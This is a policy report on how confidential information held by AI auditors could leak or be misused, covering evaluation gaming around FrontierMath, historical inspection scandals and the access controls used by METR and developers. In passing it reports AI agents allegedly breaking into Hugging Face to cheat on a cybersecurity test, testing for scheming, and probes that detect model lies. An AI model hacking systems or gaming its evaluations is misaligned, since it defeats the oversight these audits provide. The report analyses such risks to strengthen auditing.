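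### Sabotage

A saboteur wants to know where a training run is happening, when interrupting it would do the most damage, and what the developer would fail to notice. The location is often the easiest to find, because large data centres appear in planning documents and satellite images. A leaked compute log would also reveal which site is running the important job and how far it has got, and a leaked security review would reveal which parts of the system nobody monitors.

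Information about gaps in monitoring could be much more useful to a saboteur than a data center's address, because a hidden fault can ruin more work than a shutdown. A training run on 50,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each costs $2.4 million a day (50,000 × 24 × $2). If an attack shuts the site down, the developer notices at once and can usually restart from its last checkpoint, so it loses the time since that checkpoint plus the time needed for repairs. If the attack instead causes a fault that the developer finds only after 30 days, it may have to discard $72 million of work.

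These records matter more if governments regard an AI project as a military threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. According to the paper, states can already sabotage a rival's AI project by means such as cyberattacks, and each may hold back from an attempt at dominance because it expects the others to sabotage it. The paper compares this with nuclear deterrence and states that it describes this dynamic without advocating attacks.

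Such a threat works only if a state can tell which projects are dangerous and act before they finish. A compute log would help with both. If a government believed that a rival was six weeks from completing a decisive model, the run's end date would be its deadline for an attack. Foreign intelligence services would then target an auditor that held the logs of several companies, whatever the auditor's purpose.

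Leaked logs could also reassure a rival government. If they showed that a new data centre was only serving customers, the government would have less reason to attack it. But if the logs contained unexplained chip-hours, a foreign intelligence analyst couldn't ask the developer about them, as an auditor could, and might assume the worst.

### Outsiders who learn how safeguards work

Someone trying to misuse a public model normally has to learn by trial and error. The developer can watch these attempts, close the account and fix the weakness. An auditor's notes record the results of a much better-informed search, and someone who obtained them could skip most of the attempts that would have alerted the developer.

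Auditors with deep access learn the most about a model's harmful capabilities and the ways round its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator obtains this information by fine-tuning the model and examining its safety filters. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only version of the model for their own cyberattack, without leaking anything.

How long such notes stay dangerous depends on the weakness. A developer can correct a badly set filter in a day, but weaknesses that come from how it trains its models may last through several releases. The notes are most dangerous between the discovery of a weakness and its repair, because a developer can't fix a problem that the auditor hasn't yet reported.

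The model under test, as well as human attackers, could try to obtain an auditor's test files. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide.

### Developers who learn the auditor's tests

An auditor also needs to keep some information secret from the developer. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 computing jobs in a quarter and left 20 of them out of its declaration. If the auditor inspects 100 jobs at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. If the developer learns in advance which 100 the auditor will inspect, the chance can fall to zero. Test questions also lose their value if the developer has trained the model on them.

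A dispute in January 2025 showed how a developer can obtain a test used on its own models. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI had paid for it and had many of the answers. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described how the contractors who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and were told not even to email about the problems. The post's author believed that most of the contractors expected only Epoch AI to run the test.

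Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI did not explain at that point who owned the problems or who could see them.

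OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that OpenAI "has the dataset" and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the figure. When Epoch AI published its clarification, it was still finalising the set of 50 problems that would allow an independent check. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu admitted his organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

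None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. But *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, argues that a developer can benefit from having a test even without training on its answers. If it can run the test whenever it likes, it can try many versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score.

Luck alone can make this misleading. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 25 per cent of problems like these in the long run. On 300 problems, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is

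√(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The best of 20 independent results will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, so the developer would report nearly 30 per cent for a model whose true score is 25. The real effect would be smaller, because related versions tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. An inflation of 5 points could easily go unnoticed on a reserve of 50 hidden problems, where the standard error is about 6 points. A reserve that small is better at detecting a model that has memorised hundreds of answers.

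FrontierMath measures mathematical skill, and its sponsor wanted a high score, whereas on many safety tests a developer would want the model to refuse or fail. A developer that knew the questions could, deliberately or not, end up with a model that behaves well on those questions and badly on slightly different ones. Auditors can't fully prevent this by guarding their own files, because testing a model on the developer's servers means sending the questions there.

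### What an attacker gains beyond hacking the developer

Nearly everything an auditor receives is also on the developer's systems, so a thief could steal it from there instead. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies' security at about level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders but not states. The article also says that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about the company's technology.

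How much an auditor adds to the danger depends on the attacker. Let p be the chance that an attacker breaks into the developer in a given year, and q the chance that the same attacker breaks into the auditor. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a capable state has an 80 per cent chance of stealing the information from the developer and a 90 per cent chance of stealing it from the auditor. Using an auditor then raises the state's total chance from 80 to 98 per cent, but the state would probably have got the information anyway. If a criminal gang's chances are 5 and 20 per cent, its total rises from 5 to 24 per cent, nearly five times the original risk. These numbers are invented, and an auditor holds only part of what the developer has, but they suggest that a poorly protected auditor mainly helps attackers who couldn't have broken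 into the developer.

Even a state could gain something extra from an auditor's files, because they contain material that no single developer has. METR's study of early 2026 drew on confidential access to models from four companies, and a thief would have to break into all four to get the same material from its original owners. The auditor's tests and its draft conclusions about each company's weaknesses may not exist anywhere else.

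METR's six embedded evaluators at Anthropic use the company's hardware, so more of the material can stay inside Anthropic's defences, and the main added risk is having six more insiders. Anthropic trusts many more outsiders than that. In April 2026, it restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to a few dozen organisations because of the model's hacking ability. A security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, estimated that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access. However, most of them could only query the model, while METR's staff can read internal documents.

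### Has an AI auditor ever leaked?

There is no public case of a developer's confidential records leaking from an established AI auditor, and Charnock and colleagues judged such leaks unlikely. In the nearest known case, members of a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and combined them with details from a data breach at another company, Mercor, to guess where the model was.

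Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the member only as a third-party contractor, and the reports don't name the firm. "Evaluates" could mean an independent safety test or routine work rating a model's answers. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment, and the group reportedly avoided using the model for hacking. The case combined an outsider's legitimate login with information from an unrelated leak. An auditor's login could be misused in the same way, whatever the contractor's job was.

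Attackers have also targeted METR directly. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an API key for public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. Two months after the theft, METR saw attackers systematically probing its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. The March incident looks like ordinary theft of computing time, but the later probing could have led to a leak of audit data.

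A clean public record is weak evidence that leaks are rare when there have been so few audits. If one audit in 20 led to a leak, there would still be about a 21 per cent chance (0.95^30) that 30 audits would produce none. Some leaks may also never become public. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and an auditor who lets something slip in conversation may not realise it. METR keeps an internal log of slips and near-misses, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). If other auditors did the same and shared the totals, developers could estimate the risk from more than a handful of reported cases.

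## What happened when inspectors in other fields lost or misused secrets?

AI auditing is too new to have much of a record, but weapons inspectors and financial regulators have handled sensitive information for decades. Some of their failures led to court cases, parliamentary inquiries and new rules. In Iraq and Iran, the secrets belonged to the government under inspection, while the accounting firms KPMG and PwC misused secrets that belonged to public authorities.

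### UNSCOM: intelligence agents among the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM began without a formal budget. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced it, national governments lent and paid for almost all of UNSCOM's staff and supplied much of its equipment.

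The United States used a UN weapons-monitoring system to spy on the Iraqi army, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post. The UN inspection agency, UNSCOM, had cameras at Iraqi weapons sites, and at first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that picked up ordinary messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages were valuable to US military planners but had little to do with banned weapons.

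The US government decided not to tell either of UNSCOM's chairmen about the antennas, though UNSCOM's leaders knew about a separate operation that listened to the radio traffic Iraq used to hide things from inspectors. Officials told Gellman they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control but thought discovery unlikely.

Gellman relied on anonymous officials and on documents describing the operation. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found any antennas. A State Department spokesman would neither confirm nor deny it.

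The effect on access is hard to establish. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them back. Press reports of spying appeared in the following weeks, so they can't have caused the departure. But Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of gathering intelligence and had barred American inspectors for a time. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, thought the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. UN inspectors did not resume work until late 2002, and UNMOVIC found that Iraq had worked on prohibited missiles while they were away.

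In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that governments be allowed to give intelligence to the inspectors but get none back (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). The panel also said that the UN should employ inspectors directly where it could, and that nobody should use the inspections for any purpose outside the Security Council's resolutions.

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) hired most of its staff on UN contracts and bought most of its own equipment. The drawback was that borrowed staff had been free and, in the early years, were often their countries' best experts. According to The Washington Institute, the Security Council also took a much larger role in managing UNMOVIC. The new inspectors therefore depended less on individual governments but had less freedom from the Council as a whole.

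### Iran's accusations against the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. To do this in Iran, it has collected detailed information about nuclear sites and the people who work there. Attackers have killed Iranian nuclear scientists and sabotaged Iranian plants, and many observers attribute the attacks to Israel. Iran says that information from the IAEA helped the attackers.

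Iran has made several accusations, and the evidence for them varies. In November 2011, its envoy complained that the IAEA had made scientists into targets by naming them in a report (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). It is clear how the names got out, because the agency itself released them. But assassins had already killed at least two Iranian nuclear scientists by then, so they evidently had other ways to identify their targets.

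Information could also spread through the IAEA's ordinary reporting. In June 2021, saboteurs attacked a plant at Karaj, damaging IAEA cameras, and Iran limited the agency's access that September. An Iranian official complained about details in IAEA reports, according to Iran International. The reports go to member states and often leak to the press. Israel is a member, so it can read them without a leak.

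The most serious allegation is that IAEA staff supplied the addresses of 16 scientists whom Israel killed. Iran's consul general in India made this claim after Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, according to *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (Singh, 2025). Iran was still accusing the agency more broadly of breaching confidentiality in September 2026, according to a report from its state news agency, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (IRNA, 2026). No public evidence shows that an attacker obtained an address from an inspector's files.

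In an earlier dispute about a leaked document that Iran had submitted, the IAEA denied being the source. Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, also asked Iran for evidence that the agency had played a part in the killings. Iran sent him a book published by an Iranian news agency, according to a letter quoted by The Tower, a partisan outlet. Iran has itself released IAEA-related material, which The Jerusalem Post reported it may have obtained by hacking.

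The IAEA still lost access. In June 2025, Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation, and by 4 July the inspectors had left, according to Iran International. In December, Iran was allowing inspections only at sites that had not been attacked (Baghishov, 2025, *Iran VP rejects IAEA's claim to inspect attacked nuclear facilities*). The leak allegations were only part of the reason, since Iran also accused the agency's head of bias and of failing to condemn the attacks. Iran has demanded tighter control of IAEA reports, but no reform comparable to the creation of UNMOVIC has followed.

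### KPMG: knowing which audits the inspectors would check

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms, including KPMG, by checking a selection of their audits of other companies. It keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits.

KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect its work for the PCAOB. Sweet took the confidential list of planned 2015 inspections with him, according to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order whose facts KPMG admitted. Within days, his new superiors asked him for the list. Another PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG that summer. In March 2016 her friend Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and was angry about missing a promotion, phoned her and read out the names of 13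 KPMG clients.

KPMG could still change the files on these audits because professional standards gave a firm 45 days after an audit report to assemble its final records, which had not yet passed. KPMG staff reviewed the records for seven banks on Wada's list and suggested revisions. One partner hid the purpose by telling colleagues it was routine work on all 35 banks in an internal programme.

The 2016 inspections then produced no criticism of how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a weak point for years. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks and found problems with the audits of these allowances at six. If each of the original seven had also had a 60 per cent chance of a problem, the chance that all seven would pass was

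0.4^7 ≈ 0.0016, or about 1 in 600

This is unusually direct evidence that advance knowledge can change the result of an inspection, although ten banks are a small sample and may have differed from the original seven.

In February 2017, Wada passed on a list of 47 audits. David Middendorf, who ran audit quality at KPMG, called the information "too good not to use". But a warning from Sweet made one partner suspect that KPMG had confidential information. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB.

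KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, in a settlement that also covered staff who had cheated on training exams. Four people pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months.

Courts had thrown out all six people's convictions by March 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain "property", and later court rulings narrowed the meaning of that word. In a July 2023 *Motion Information Statement* to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, prosecutors conceded that the inspection lists were not property because they had value only for regulation. Other penalties lasted longer. The SEC barred all six from practising before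 it, and most lost or gave up their accounting licences. The PCAOB (2022) also fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff.

KPMG now locks its electronic records within two business days of an audit report and has moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice. The PCAOB tightened security around its data and opened an ethics tip line. The shorter deadline is probably the most useful change, because a stolen list helps a firm much less once it can no longer edit the files.

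### PwC Australia: selling what the Treasury had shared

Australia's Treasury consulted outside tax specialists on rules to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax. In December 2013, PwC partner Peter Collins signed a confidentiality agreement to take part, according to the Australian Senate's *PwC: A calculated breach of trust* (2023). He then shared confidential plans with colleagues in Australia and abroad, and PwC used them to pitch for work from multinational companies.

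PwC made at least A$2.5 million from the information, according to the Senate committee findings reported in Government News' *Report finds 'aggressive', 'deliberate' strategy by PwC to misuse tax information*. The committee thought A$180 million a year in tax was at risk (Needs, 2023, *PwC partners held 'no regard for their obligation to confidentiality'*), though Australia did not necessarily lose that money.

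The main breach happened in 2015 and 2016, but the public learned of it only in 2023, after the Tax Practitioners Board had given Collins a two-year ban from acting as a tax agent. According to Jackson, PwC told the Senate committee that at least 67 current and former staff might have known about the leak. The committee accused the firm of a deliberate cover-up and returned to the subject in *PwC: The Cover-up Worsens the Crime* (Australian Senate, 2024). PwC later sold its Australian government consulting business for A$1, and in 2024 Parliament raised the penalties for promoting tax-avoidance schemes.

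PwC was advising the Treasury, not inspecting it, but its position resembled that of an AI auditor that also sells consulting. Collins had signed a clear promise of secrecy, but the Treasury had no reliable way to see what happened to its plans inside PwC, where his colleagues had a financial reason to use them.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, tried to deal with such problems in advance. The treaty lets inspectors into military sites and commercial chemical plants, where they could see secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) sets the rules for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

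Under the annex, inspectors may request only the information they need for their task. They may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to the treaty. They must take away as little confidential material as possible, and photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one site can stay locked up there. Where possible, the OPCW stores information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it came from.

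**Classification.** Information is confidential if the inspected country designates it so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that releasing it could harm the country or the treaty. The OPCW has three grades, with increasingly strict handling (Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected). The organisation's confidentiality policy, OPCW (2017), forbids countries from designating information as confidential to conceal a violation. Some information, including each country's declarations about its chemicals and plants, must also go to the other member countries.

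**Need to know.** Each job at the OPCW has a written description of the confidential information its holder needs. The OPCW gives a country at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on that country's territory. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex separately forbids them to disclose confidential information after their jobs end.

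Under managed access, an inspected country can shield equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, but it must still show that it is complying with the treaty. Suppose inspectors want to know whether a factory has made a nerve agent, and its owner wants to protect a secret process for making pesticides. The owner could cover the control panels and remove papers from the offices. The inspectors could take samples and run a test that shows only whether chemicals on the treaty's lists are present. If the owner won't let them into a building, it must offer other evidence that the building isn't being used for weapons.

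The treaty's most detailed managed-access rules cover *challenge inspections*, which a country can request at short notice when it suspects another of cheating. No country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so these rules have hardly been tested in a real confrontation.

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate if there are sufficient signs of a breach or a member country alleges one. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A separate Confidentiality Commission handles breaches that involve both a country and the OPCW. The OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret through an inspector could not recover its losses from the organisation.

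### What AI auditors could borrow

Managed access could work well for narrow questions about AI. If an auditor wants to know whether a developer trained a model on the questions from a safety test, the developer could search its training data in front of the auditor and show only the matches. The auditor would need some assurance that the search covered all the data, but would not need to read the rest of it.

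Letting a site hide its secrets works less well when inspectors need those secrets to answer their questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the substances that concern inspectors, so a manufacturer can often hide its process without hiding a violation. An AI auditor might ask why a new model deceives people more often than the last one, and the explanation may lie in the training method that the developer most wants to protect. Hiding that method would then end the inquiry. A rule like the OPCW's ban on using confidentiality to conceal violations would help only if the developer and auditor had already agreed on what counted as a violation.

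AI auditors could apply the main lesson of the KPMG case by having developers finalize their compute logs and test records before learning which ones the auditor will examine. But an auditor may not be able to recover from a leak as easily as the PCAOB did, because KPMG had many other bank audits to inspect, while an AI developer may have only one new flagship model. The auditor should therefore keep a second set of test questions in reserve in case the developer learns the first.

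UNMOVIC's preference for owning its equipment is harder for AI auditors to copy. METR's embedded staff work on Anthropic's hardware, which could let the company see which files they open and infer what they suspect. An auditor with its own computers would have more privacy, but the developer would have to let its secrets onto machines it does not control. Auditors could keep their plans on their own machines and examine the developer's records on the developer's machines.

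The one-way rule for intelligence would suit a private auditor that receives government warnings about threats. The government could tell the auditor that hackers were targeting a certain type of system without receiving the developer's records in return. The rule fits the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation less well, because they are part of governments that also have intelligence services. A foreign developer might reasonably want a legal barrier between these bodies and the intelligence services.

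A record of who had opened which files could have helped in both the Iranian and Australian cases. It could have shown the Treasury where to start looking for a leak, and it could help an auditor answer a false accusation. But Collins was allowed to know the Treasury's plans, so a log of his reading would have looked normal, and a file log doesn't record what people say in conversation.

### Where the comparison fails

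A chemical inspector can steal a formula but can't carry away a working factory, whereas a copy of a model's weights is a working model. The 8-terabyte model in the earlier example would take less than two hours to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second:

8 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 6,400 seconds

Many secrets lose their value faster than model weights do. KPMG's list was of little use once the inspections were over, and the tax plans stopped being secret when the government announced them. Stolen weights remain useful for as long as the model does, and no investigation can recover them, so the OPCW's rules on breaches would apply too late to help. Its practice of leaving sensitive material at the inspected site is a better precedent.

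The OPCW also has the backing of nearly every country, whereas most AI auditors are small private organisations. A developer could sue an auditor for breach of contract, but a non-profit with a few dozen staff could never pay for the loss of a frontier model. If an auditor loses a developer's trust, few others could replace it. Iraq went almost four years without UN inspectors even though the Security Council wanted them there. An AI auditor has much less power to insist on returning, since its access generally depends on the developer's consent.

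AI auditing has no equivalent of the Confidentiality Commission either. A developer that suspects an auditor of leaking can decide for itself whether the auditor is guilty and end the auditor's access the same day, even if it really objects to the auditor's findings. A regulator for AI auditors could hear such disputes.

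## Which access controls do developers and auditors use?

No outside body judges who leaked what, so auditors and developers depend on preventing leaks. In February 2026, METR published an outline of its precautions, which mainly address leaks through conversation and through its computer systems but also limit what a dishonest employee could take.

### How METR guards what it learns

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to material that only one project team may see. The scheme covers METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers, as well as its access to unreleased models. Staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names, so nobody has to remember how secret something is. Software blocks some mistakes, such as sharing a document outside METR without first marking it as shareable. The scheme still depends on staff choosing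 the right level.

METR applies its strictest rules to unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its transcripts, so someone who stole the login of an employee on another project could do neither. METR also gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Anyone who overhears them, or finds one stray message, learns that METR is testing something but not whose model it is. However, a message saying that playful-panda's tests must finish by a certain Tuesday would identify the model if a developer launched one that day.

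METR makes a secret copy of its testing code for each evaluation. Its agents (programs that let a model use tools and carry out tasks) are public, and all its core staff can see the code that analyses results. If an evaluator adapted this shared code to a new model's unusual features, everyone who could read it would learn about those features. A separate copy keeps the changes within the evaluation team, but other colleagues can't spot errors in them.

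Conversation is harder to control, so METR trains new employees one at a time, with live mock questioning, and gives them standard replies to sensitive questions. It warns staff against confirming even that they don't have access to something. If an employee truthfully told a journalist that they had no access to three developers' unreleased models but declined to comment on a fourth's, the journalist could infer that they had access to the fourth's. METR also warns staff about meeting titles that appear on room-booking screens, rooms with poor soundproofing, and bets on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

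METR's staff may say that a particular company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. But they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has a model close to being able to do some task, because listeners would reasonably assume that the evaluator had seen the unreleased models.

Staff can report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel, and METR reviews each slip or near-miss to find out what went wrong. It also praises people who handle secrets carefully. If METR only punished mistakes, staff would probably report fewer of them.

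METR's staff log in with FIDO2, a standard that usually relies on a small hardware key. The key's response works only on the genuine website, so an attacker who lures an employee to a fake login page gets nothing they can reuse. Most services also require an approved computer. But programs often log in with a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and a hardware key doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token. Hurel and colleagues describe a theft, reported in August 2025, of tokens used by Drift, a chatbot that businesses connect to their customer records. The thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of those businesses' data. The API key that METR lost in March 2026 was a similar credential.

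Monitoring can catch some intrusions that access controls fail to prevent. Most of METR's platforms send their logs to a central system, which looks for hijacked accounts and unauthorised access to data and escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. A thief could copy an archive of transcripts in minutes, so an alert may come too late to prevent the loss, but it could still stop the thief from returning.

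METR tests and audits its security at least once a year, and has what it calls SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is a standard report in which an accounting firm examines how an organisation protects data. A Type I report gives the firm's opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. If an auditor's rule is to close employees' accounts on the day they leave, the accountants would check for a Type I report that there was a suitable procedure. For a Type II report, they would also check when the accounts were closed for a sample of people who had left.

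METR announced its certification before both of the near-misses it disclosed in August 2026. The accountants weren't necessarily wrong, because a well-designed control can still fail a month later, and a Type I report doesn't measure whether controls keep working. Neither type of report shows that an auditor could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### How developers limit what auditors can reach

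*Least privilege* means giving people only the access they need for their task. *Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping only the information needed for the task. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a filter catches requests for help with a pathogen. Under least privilege, the auditor could send requests to the filter but not change its settings. Under data minimisation, the auditor would receive the filter's error rates but not the customer conversations that the developer used to build it.

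Auditors can sometimes work without access to the model. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b to the public, OpenAI tested whether someone could fine-tune the model until it became dangerous. Gomez and colleagues describe METR's review of those tests. METR had no access to the weights and based its recommendations on documents about the method. It could judge whether the tests made sense, but not whether OpenAI had carried them out correctly.

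Gomez and colleagues sort information into four classes and recommend stricter access controls for the more sensitive ones. A developer could apply the same controls to outside auditors as well as internal ones.

| Kind of information | Typical sensitivity | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|
| Structural, such as organisation charts and policies | Low to medium | Ordinary company systems |
| Procedural, such as system documentation | Medium | Ordinary systems, with a confidentiality agreement and limits on handling documents |
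| Operational, such as interviews and incident records | Medium to high | Controlled access, set procedures for interviews, supervised reading of staff messages |
| Technical, such as weights and logs | High | Clean room, limits on time and queries, monitored sessions |

The grades are a sensible start, but the same secret can appear in categories with different grades. If an engineer mentions a model's width and number of layers in an interview, the notes get weaker protection than a settings file containing the same two numbers.

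A *clean room* is an isolated environment where auditors can examine material but can't take it away. Gomez and colleagues describe one in which auditors use a virtual desktop, which shows them a computer running elsewhere. The desktop connects only to approved models and blocks the clipboard, external drives and screen capture. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that decrypt a model's weights, the auditor has to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. Guarding a room can stop people from photographing the screen, but they can still remember details such as a number. The developer also logs everything the auditor does.

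In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. By October 2026, METR's staff had desks and company hardware at Anthropic. A developer that provides the auditor's laptop can apply its own security settings, record activity and lock the machine when the work ends. The developer can also have an employee sit with the auditor to explain unfamiliar records and prevent the auditor from opening unrelated ones, but the auditor may be reluctant to follow up a suspicion in front of the employee.

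A *clean team* is a small group that is allowed to see sensitive material but takes no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict. Companies use clean teams when they plan to merge with a competitor. Each company gives its prices to outside lawyers and consultants, who tell the executives only what they need to judge the deal. If the merger falls through, neither sales department has seen the other's prices.

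An AI auditor could let two people read a developer's training methods, keep them off work for other developers for a year, and have them share only their conclusions with colleagues. This would reduce the risk of evaluators carrying know-how between rivals, while still letting the auditor work for several companies. A small auditor would find this hard. With 12 qualified evaluators and four developers, it could form four teams of three, but nobody who had seen one developer's methods could help check another's.

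Developers can also limit how long an auditor has access and how many queries it can make. In 2025, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Gomez and colleagues report that OpenAI let Apollo read the models' raw chains of thought for a limited period and at a limited rate. Apollo could examine the reasoning behind a suspicious action, but would have struggled to collect enough text to train another model to imitate them.

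Gomez and colleagues don't give the actual limits, but an invented example shows how a limit can affect the results. Suppose an auditor may read 200 transcripts a day for 20 days, or 4,000 in total. If the model reasons about deceiving its users in one transcript in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one example is

1 − 0.999^4000 ≈ 98 per cent

If it does so in only one transcript in 10,000, the chance is

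1 − 0.9999^4000 ≈ 33 per cent

The auditor would probably miss the rarer behavior, although tests that tempt the model to deceive could make the behavior more common. A developer could also let the auditor read many more transcripts inside a clean room, where copying them in bulk is much harder.

Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of the security risks they identify. To keep an evaluator's access from outlasting the work, they recommend credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for closing accounts, and an end date in the contract. To protect against stolen logins, they recommend that developers assess an evaluator's security before granting access.

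In their table, the developer alone is responsible for every technical control, and the developer and auditor share responsibility for nearly all the others. This makes sense for the developer's servers, but METR has to install its own login system and separate its own code. The table has no row for model manipulation, the ability to change a model's internals, which they consider the riskiest kind of access. The closest control is fine-tuning in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where changes can't reach the model that customers use. They list it as a protection against people bypassing safeguards.

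### How much access is enough?

Least privilege is hard to apply without knowing how much access a task needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this with simulated audits. They trained small neural networks, called *probes*, to answer an auditor's question from the information available to the auditor. They varied the probe's depth of access to the model, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and its size.

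In one simulation, the auditor estimated how differently small classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) treated two groups. Access to the classifiers' internals did little to improve the estimates. For the larger probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Unequal treatment shows up in a classifier's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs to see enough of them.

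Deeper access mattered much more in the simulation where the developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the classifier's response to a different input. The researchers scored a probe by how often it would rank a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, and extra queries didn't help. Access to the raw number behind the answer added 0.08 on average. Access to the network layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

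Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with access to only that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. Probes with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

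A developer that opens only one layer because of this result may set a limit that suits one model but is too tight for another. In Mistral, one of the four models, deeper layers kept revealing more. The probes were also trained on lies that models told when instructed to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra access or data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had fit the training lies too closely.

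These experiments support limiting access when an auditor knows exactly what to look for. They provide little evidence about how much access an auditor needs to find a new kind of problem, and they didn't cover documents or compute logs. The cheating and fairness simulations also used tiny classifiers, so their results may not generalize well to frontier models.

### One training log, from request to deletion

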